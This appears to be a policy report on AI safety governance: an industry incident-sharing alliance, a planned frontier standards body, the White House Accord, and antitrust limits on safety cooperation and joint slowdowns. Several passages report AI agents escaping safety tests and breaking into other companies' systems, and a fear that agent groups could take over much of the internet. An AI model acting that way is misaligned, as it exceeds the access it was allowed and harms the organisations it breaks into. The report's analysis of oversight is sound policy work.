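This dispute had already led to one coalition. In December 2023, five months after the Frontier Model Forum began, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI. Its founders included companies and universities, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Project leaders make the AI Alliance's technical decisions, and its steering committee stays out of their daily work. IBM also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which concentrates on security, but Meta did not, although it had signed the open letter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are meanwhile planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI together.

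The split is only partial. NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation take part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In December NVIDIA named Anthropic among the companies helping customers build on OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for restricting what agents can do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also sponsor the Coalition for Secure AI, which does not campaign for open weights. Anthropic is evidently willing to work with NVIDIA on security, and it might have joined the alliance if the alliance had left out its message to policymakers. But sending that message was one of NVIDIA's reasons for creating the alliance.

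The absence of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain. Both have released open-weight models, and Tech.eu cites an earlier report that both signed the open letter, which eventually had more than 200 signatories. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was not a member, Weatherford mentioned the queue of applicants but did not say that OpenAI was in it. Google has an indirect presence through its subsidiary Wiz.

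The absence of the leading closed developers will hurt SAFE most. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have caused some of the best-known incidents in which agents escaped a test and hacked another company. If neither developer joins, SAFE may hear about such incidents only from the victims, who know what the agent did on their own systems but can't see its instructions or the design of the test. Hugging Face, for example, had a log of 17,000 actions by the agent but still could not identify the model. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to the absent developers' models and may be able to supply some of the missing information, but only about incidents on their own services.

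Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers needed to take part. He also wanted the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Such rules might make companies less afraid to report problems, because they would know in advance what liability an admission could bring.

### What 120 members can do

When Tech.eu asked whether the alliance was symbolic, Weatherford pointed to the number of participants. A request from 120 organisations in banking, telecoms and software is more persuasive in Washington than one from a chip maker. But the number of members is a poor measure of commitment, because they can join without promising to report their own failures.

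SAFE's size should help it find patterns in accidents. If each member had a 2% chance per year of a particular kind of accident, a group of six would expect one about every eight years, while a group of 120 would expect two or three a year and could start comparing them almost immediately. The larger group would also include many companies that use agents in ordinary business, whose accidents may differ from those in a developer's laboratory.

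But large groups are bad at making members contribute, as Olson predicted. A company that hides its accidents can still read SAFE's recommendations, and among 120 members its silence would be hard to notice. Confidentiality also gets harder to protect as more people handle the reports. SAFE could limit this risk by letting only a small independent team read them, as NASA does with reports from pilots. That team would need enough money and expertise to investigate companies that may also fund it.

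## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up to write common safety standards for developers of the most capable models. It is unrelated to SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's scheme for sharing incident findings. The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and do not appear to have done so by early December. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, in September, so the plans may have changed since.

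### From a federal watchdog to a private body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thought AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human was probably only a few years away. He asked the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable models before release.

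The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and how well its guardrails held. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would be involved where national security was at stake. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

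Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but not weaker models from start-ups and universities. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. The body would answer to the US government and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

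Rivals welcomed the proposal. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration.

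Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

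Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remained DeepMind's chair and planned to spend more time on policy. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Hassabis supported it and pointed readers back to his own proposal. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name and reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

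### What SAFA would do

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李, is the fullest public summary of The Information's report. It lists four functions for the authority: supporting outside tests of models before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, working out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and qualifying auditors.

Turning promises into practice may be the most useful of these. Two developers might each promise to strengthen their safeguards once a model can give a novice "substantial" help with a biological weapon, but each can decide for itself what counts as substantial. SAFA could define a test in which 50 people with no laboratory training plan a procedure using the model and another 50 plan it without. It could then rule that the promise takes effect if the group using the model succeeds more than twice as often. Both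 developers would have to strengthen their safeguards at the same threshold, and an outsider could check whether they had. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking for measurable thresholds like this in 2026.

Incident rules would settle which events a developer must report, to whom and how soon. SAFE has already drafted reporting deadlines for its own members. If SAFA and SAFE don't cooperate, a developer might report a runaway agent to SAFA while the company the agent broke into reported the same event to SAFE. SAFA would then know what instructions the agent had received and SAFE would know what damage it did, but neither would know both.

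Auditors and testers need standards as much as developers do. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The model reached the internet because Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test environment. Irregular described the error as the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A common checklist for isolating test environments would cost little and give no company an advantage, so it would be a sensible first standard for SAFA to write.

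### What the founders have not decided

The biggest gap concerns who would have to follow the standards. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier, but its founders have not settled the rules for membership. They expect Meta and many open-weight developers to be outside the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to these developers later if their models become capable enough.

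Members of the working group also disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to add tests of its own. Nobody has decided how the two would divide the work. The White House complicated this further in August, when leading developers agreed to let officials review closed frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the White House has not published the details.

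Running its own tests would give SAFA first-hand evidence instead of reports from companies. But a body with early access to every leading developer's models would attract spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns. SAFA could reduce that risk by designing the tests and letting qualified auditors run them on the developers' computers.

The founders have considered several people to lead SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The mix suggests that the companies want both parties to accept the body. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Each would have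 a conflict of interest, because METR might apply to become one of SAFA's qualified auditors and OpenAI would be subject to its standards. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

The founders have also not announced any penalties. The comparison with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) matters most on this point, because both Hassabis and SAFA's planners used it as their model.

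### How FINRA works and what SAFA would lack

FINRA is a non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. An expelled firm can no longer do ordinary brokerage business with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

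| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary testing at first; later a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal | None |
| Checks | Examines its members | Tests models with federal agencies | Supports outside tests; may run its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory | Not announced |
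| Board | More public than industry governors | To include independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Funding | Firms it regulates | Mostly industry | Not announced |

FINRA's strongest power, expulsion, depends on compulsory membership. Suppose following a rule costs a broker $5 million a year, and FINRA has a 20% chance of catching a firm that ignores it. A $10 million fine would then cost a firm that breaks the rule an average of $2 million a year, less than it would spend on complying. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to make compliance cheaper. Expulsion works better because it threatens the firm's whole business.

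SAFA could write fines into its membership contract and require members to pay a deposit that they would lose for breaking a rule. But a developer that expected to gain more from an early release than it would lose could accept the penalty or resign first. It could still sell its models after SAFA expelled it. Expulsion would do some harm to its reputation, and it might lose some customers if banks or cloud providers insisted on SAFA's approval. SAFA therefore depends much more than FINRA does on buyers caring about its standards.

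The SEC's supervision of FINRA protects the public, because the SEC can reject a weak rule. It also protects small brokers, who can appeal to the SEC if they think FINRA has treated them unfairly. Nobody outside SAFA could reject its rules or hear appeals. If the founders wrote a lenient standard for themselves, or a harsh one for an open-weight competitor, neither the public nor the competitor could ask a government official to overrule it.

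SAFA could partly solve this problem by following the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could report operators to their regulator. The US government showed that it can stop a model when it ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, so SAFA could agree in advance to tell the government when a member ignored a serious finding. No such agreement is publicly known, and members might share less if they expected SAFA to report them.

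FINRA's record suggests that legal powers are not enough. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault.

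FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by having more public governors than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a continuing worry that the public governors' interests can shift over time. Hassabis also wanted independent experts on the board, but SAFA's founders have not said whether they will follow his advice.

### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's report, six companies made a set of promises that overlap with SAFA's planned work. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, NVIDIA's Huang, Musk for his company xAI, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text at length. It commits each company to four layers of control:

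- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that someone acts on them.

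Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review points out. It also does not define an independent auditor, set a method for the audit or require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, withhold a critical report and still truthfully say it had kept its promise.

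The Accord originally had no deadlines either, but on 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to some. By the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

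A pledge like this is easier to agree on than a standing body. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the draft order but signed the Accord. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Accord contains almost the same principle. The Accord therefore covers three companies that are not among SAFA's founders.

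When companies only sign a pledge, nobody is employed to compare how they keep it. Suppose one signatory's auditor spends six months trying to break its controls, and another's spends a week reading its policies. Both auditors could report that the controls were working. If SAFA had a common test and a list of qualified auditors, customers could compare the two reports, and an auditor that approved bad controls could be removed from the list.

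SAFA could therefore supply much of what the Accord lacks, though probably too late for the first audits. The companies must choose their auditors by 31 December, possibly before SAFA exists. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop their own standards. They could adopt SAFA's standards, which would extend them to Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, or write looser ones that give companies a reason to ignore SAFA.

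New pledges are still appearing. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The principles ask developers and the companies that deploy AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

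### The founders' case

A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Altman argued in September that the industry should coordinate to allow enough time to develop AI safely. He said people get "very scared" when they suspect that some companies might not do the right thing, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Trust is also important in Askell and colleagues' model, and shared tests and qualified auditors would give companies better reason to trust one another.

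Anthropic and OpenAI have already made their promises about pausing depend on what competitors do, but at present each has to guess how careful the others are. SAFA could tell all three companies whether the others had met the same standard, which would make it harder to use a rival's supposed carelessness as an excuse. The effect would be weaker for competition with Meta, xAI or Chinese developers, unless they joined too.

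The founders can also argue that the government is not ready to do the job. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre was thought to have lost influence in disputes over who should lead on AI. An industry body could pay specialists enough to keep them and buy the computing power for large tests. It could revise its standards every few months, as Hassabis proposed, while Congress may take years to amend a law.

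These are good reasons to have a well-funded technical body, but they do not show that it should be free of government supervision. Hassabis's original version would have had the same money and expertise under a public official. The founders' better argument is that the White House turned down that version for now and asked them to start without government supervision. Writing tests and qualifying auditors takes time, and a future regulator could take over the results.

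### Do safety standards protect the leading companies?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few companies would write them in their own interest, a wider complaint than whether the group is a cartel under antitrust law. Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has a commercial interest too. That doesn't make him wrong, since the companies that a standard might exclude are also the most likely to notice if it favors the companies that wrote it.

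A standard can favour large developers even if nobody intends it to, because an audit team, a secure test environment and a specialist in biological weapons cost a small developer about as much as a large one. A large developer can also keep selling its existing models during a 30-day review, while a start-up with no other product and enough cash for ten months would spend a tenth of that cash waiting.

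Open-weight developers also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hassabis wanted developers to help fix critical flaws discovered after release, but an open-weight developer could not fully follow a strict version of that rule. If only closed developers write the standards, they may treat their own way of controlling a model as the only acceptable one.

Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this problem. It exempts start-ups and universities unless their models reach the frontier, so most small companies would pay nothing, and it would give open-source developers a voice on the board. A small company that had just caught up with the leaders would still have to pay. Its model could be as dangerous as theirs, so it would be hard to justify letting the company skip the tests because it couldn't afford them. SAFA could instead charge fees in proportion to revenue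 and pay for a new entrant's first assessment.

An exemption can also hurt the company that gets it. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers worried about this when the White House left open-weight models out of its August arrangement. They would face fewer obstacles, but customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Under SAFA, a bank might require approval for every model it buys, including weak ones that SAFA never intended to test. SAFA could reduce this problem by letting exempt developers take the tests voluntarily at low cost and by stating clearly that exemption does not mean failure.

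The plan as reported does not fit very well with the theory that the founders want to raise their rivals' costs. If that were their main aim, they would have good reason to include Meta and open-weight developers from the start. Instead, the first assessments would fall mainly on the founders. They might still benefit from advertising that they had been approved, or from writing rules that later become compulsory for everyone. How they set the frontier threshold will be better evidence of their motives. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be easy to defend, unlike one raised or lowered to catch a particular competitor.

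Some of the suspicion would fade if SAFA published its draft standards, let outsiders comment and gave open-weight developers votes before it decided anything important. These steps would slow SAFA down, and some biological and cyber tests would have to stay secret. But SAFA could safely publish its rules for membership, fees and appeals, because they contain nothing that would help an attacker.

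### The demand for binding rules

Senator Bernie Sanders rejects the approach altogether. He told an AI safety event in September that the world needs "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". He thinks nobody can trust technology leaders to keep their promises to slow down or to set safety standards. Four members of the Frontier Model Forum, including all three of SAFA's founders, have weakened their pause commitments, which is good evidence for his view.

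Others have made narrower versions of the same objection. Bill Gates said self-regulation is not enough for AI. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies had passed them and a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis had sketched that kind of plan in July. SAFA has no reported equivalent, because making the tests compulsory would require a willing government.

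The founders could reply that voluntary standards are a step towards law. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into "laws or regulations". A legislator would also find it easier to require a test that companies had used for two years than to invent one. This argument is plausible. Amodei called the Accord only "a start" and has asked for a federal agency that could block releases.

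But voluntary standards can make a law seem unnecessary, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts. Sacks responded to the Accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If officials respond to SAFA the same way, SAFA could delay the rules that some of its founders say they want. The companies could guard against this by publicly supporting a law that makes SAFA's tests compulsory and has a public agency enforce them.

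Even that would not give Sanders the international rules he asked for. But if the United States required models to pass the tests before they could be sold there, foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to comply, and other countries might rely on the results, as many already do with US drug approvals. Kahn points out, however, that a government building a powerful model for its own military could ignore the tests, because it does not need to sell the model in the United States.

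## What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, which is what Aidan Gomez meant when he accused the leading developers of forming a cartel. Members of a safety consortium are often rivals, so they need to know which agreements the law allows. Most of what existing consortia do, such as exchanging jailbreaks and writing tests, is probably lawful. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, and in September 2026 a group of subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that they had made one.

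### The basic rule in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. It covers agreements between separate companies, so a developer acting alone can delay its own model for as long as it likes. Companies cannot avoid the ban by acting through a consortium. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Section 1 covered American football teams' joint licensing of their logos, even though they did it through a company they owned together. Rivals who vote on a consortium's board are in a similar position.

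Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or simply produce less. The plaintiff has to prove that the companies made the agreement but not that it harmed the market, and good intentions are not a defense.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the choice between the two methods would decide the outcome for an agreement to slow down AI.

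The penalties explain why companies' lawyers are cautious. The government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and a court can make any one of the defendants pay the whole amount.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. This exemption gives safety work a clearer legal basis than US law does, but it has limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because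 it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the same companies agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

### Three Supreme Court cases on standards and safety

Radiant Burners twice asked the American Gas Association for its seal of approval for a gas heater, and the association refused. The company sued, claiming that its heater was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors influenced the decision. The association's members also included gas utilities, which allegedly refused to supply gas to any heater without the seal. Lower courts threw the case out, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). It held that the utilities' joint refusal, if proven, could be illegal in itself.

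The refusal to supply gas mattered more than the missing seal, because a customer could not use the heater without gas. The Court has since become less willing to condemn joint refusals automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) it reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. A few companies that together controlled most of the computing power for AI might well be such a group.

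The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that a restriction helps competition, but anyone who believes that competition itself is harmful, for example because it makes a product too dangerous, has to persuade Congress to change the law.

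Askell and colleagues worried that buyers cannot easily judge an AI system's safety and that much of the harm may fall on people who neither build nor buy it. An agreement on a trustworthy safety test fits competition law fairly well, because the test helps buyers choose and so helps competition. An agreement to slow down development is harder to defend. Protecting outsiders from a catastrophe may be the best reason for it, but that has little to do with competition, so a court might give it no weight.

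*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about a vote on a standard. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The steel industry, which made the rival product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

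A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled under antitrust law. Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved, argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows companies to do together. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests. Allied Tube could have presented evidence that plastic tubing was a fire hazard, but it could not pack the meeting with people who shared its economic interest. The steel producers had not broken the association's rules, so following its own bylaws does not guarantee that a consortium is complying with antitrust law.

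### Four agreements, from sharing attacks to delaying a release

Sharing attack methods carries the least antitrust risk of the four. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks without harming competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model for AI companies that want to share vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is close to this model because it covers technical warnings and limits their use to safety and security.

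A safety warning carries more antitrust risk when it reveals business plans. A developer that tells rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may also reveal how capable the model is and when it will be released. The developer could reduce the risk by leaving out dates, sending the warning only to safety staff and waiting until the others need to know. Responding jointly is riskier than sharing information. If three developers learn that a company is copying their models, each can decide on its own to close that company's account, but an agreement to close all three accounts might be an illegal boycott. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, notes that the companies sharing information about copying were reportedly unsure what they could lawfully tell one another.

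A common safety test carries somewhat more risk because it can make one company's product look worse than another's. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason, and a good test helps customers compare products. MLCommons lowers this risk because it lets outsiders join the working group, publishes its grading rules and does not require developers to act on a bad grade. A consortium would face more risk if it set a passing threshold so that a particular competitor would fail, or if a few companies packed the vote as the steel producers did.

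Members could also get into trouble under competition law if they agreed not to make their safeguards stronger than a common test requires, or not to advertise that they are stronger. Such an agreement would resemble the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning. A safety consortium should set minimum standards and leave its members free to compete by exceeding them.

Certifying auditors increases the legal risk because certification can decide who gets work. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An auditor that SAFA left off its list could lose such contracts, so it would have good reason to sue. SAFA could protect itself by publishing objective criteria, keeping rival auditors out of the decision, explaining refusals in writing and offering an independent appeal.

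Developers without a certified audit could also be hurt. If each bank decides for itself to buy only audited models, there is no agreement among the banks. If the large cloud providers agreed to refuse every model without SAFA's approval, their agreement would closely resemble what the gas utilities allegedly did to Radiant Burners. It would make SAFA's standards far more effective but also increase SAFA's legal risk. Members should not agree on what to pay auditors either, since buyers can break the law by fixing prices, just as sellers can.

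Delaying a release together carries the most legal risk of the four, because a court could treat it as a simple agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight think companies that agree to slow down are in a much weaker legal position than companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetables. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI risk, included a joint pause among the useful kinds of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), but he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

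The possible damages are large. Suppose three developers agree to delay their next models by two months, and the better models would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each of ten million subscribers. The subscribers lose $100 million and can claim triple that amount, $300 million, and one developer might have to pay all of it.

A delay would be easier to defend if it were short and necessary for a joint test. SAFA could, for example, ask members to wait 30 days so that outside testers could finish, and then let each member decide whether to release. An open-ended delay, a limit on the number of models per year or a fine for launching early would be harder to justify. A delay ordered by the government would be safest, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another.

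Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity in this way. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hold regular meetings on standards, and the president's signature does not protect them if they discuss launch dates there.

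### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was asking for the kind of cooperation that is riskiest under competition law. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and that the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

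Amodei did not want to stop development. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he said, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have been of little use.

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

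Only the second step clearly needs competitors to agree. Holland & Knight list some limits that competitors might agree on, including limits on the computing power they use for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least allow them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

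### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They argue that a slower pace makes a subscription worth less.

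Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The subscribers do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

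Plaintiffs' first difficulty will be proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often say or do similar things without one. The public replies to Amodei were vague and set no limit or date. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to adopt outside evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

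Public statements can still be evidence of a private agreement. If the judge lets the case continue, the subscribers could demand the companies' internal messages, which would be more revealing than social media posts. The subscribers would then have to show that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade and that it harmed them. Proving harm would be difficult because they would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

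The case looks weak on the public evidence, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. But even a weak case may make companies' lawyers more nervous about safety meetings, and future plaintiffs may have better evidence if SAFA's members adopt written limits.

The FTC, unlike the subscribers, can act against an invitation to collude that no competitor accepts. In 2006 it settled a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. An essay that asks the government for permission is very different from that invitation, but an executive who wants to persuade competitors to slow down is still safer addressing the proposal to Congress.

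### Whether developers need a waiver

Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The two disagree less than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic can both hire evaluators and help write tests without an exemption, but Amodei wanted legal protection for limits on the pace of development, which carry much more legal risk.

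The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, used the phrase "moat-digging" to describe his worry that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Two Biden administration officials largely agreed. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, said AI had no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption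 because the law does not prohibit it.

These officials answered only part of Amodei's question. They gave companies good reason to feel safe about sharing information on threats and testing models, but none promised that a joint delay would be legal. Kanter's answer in particular relies on people being able to easily tell genuine safety work from a cartel. A slowdown could be both, since it might prevent a disaster while sparing the companies from racing one another.

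Other critics doubted the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The American Conservative made the same complaint about Amodei's wider programme, though it also quoted his view that the most effective method would be regulation covering every US frontier developer. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that he mainly wanted a private cartel, but established companies can benefit from regulation too.

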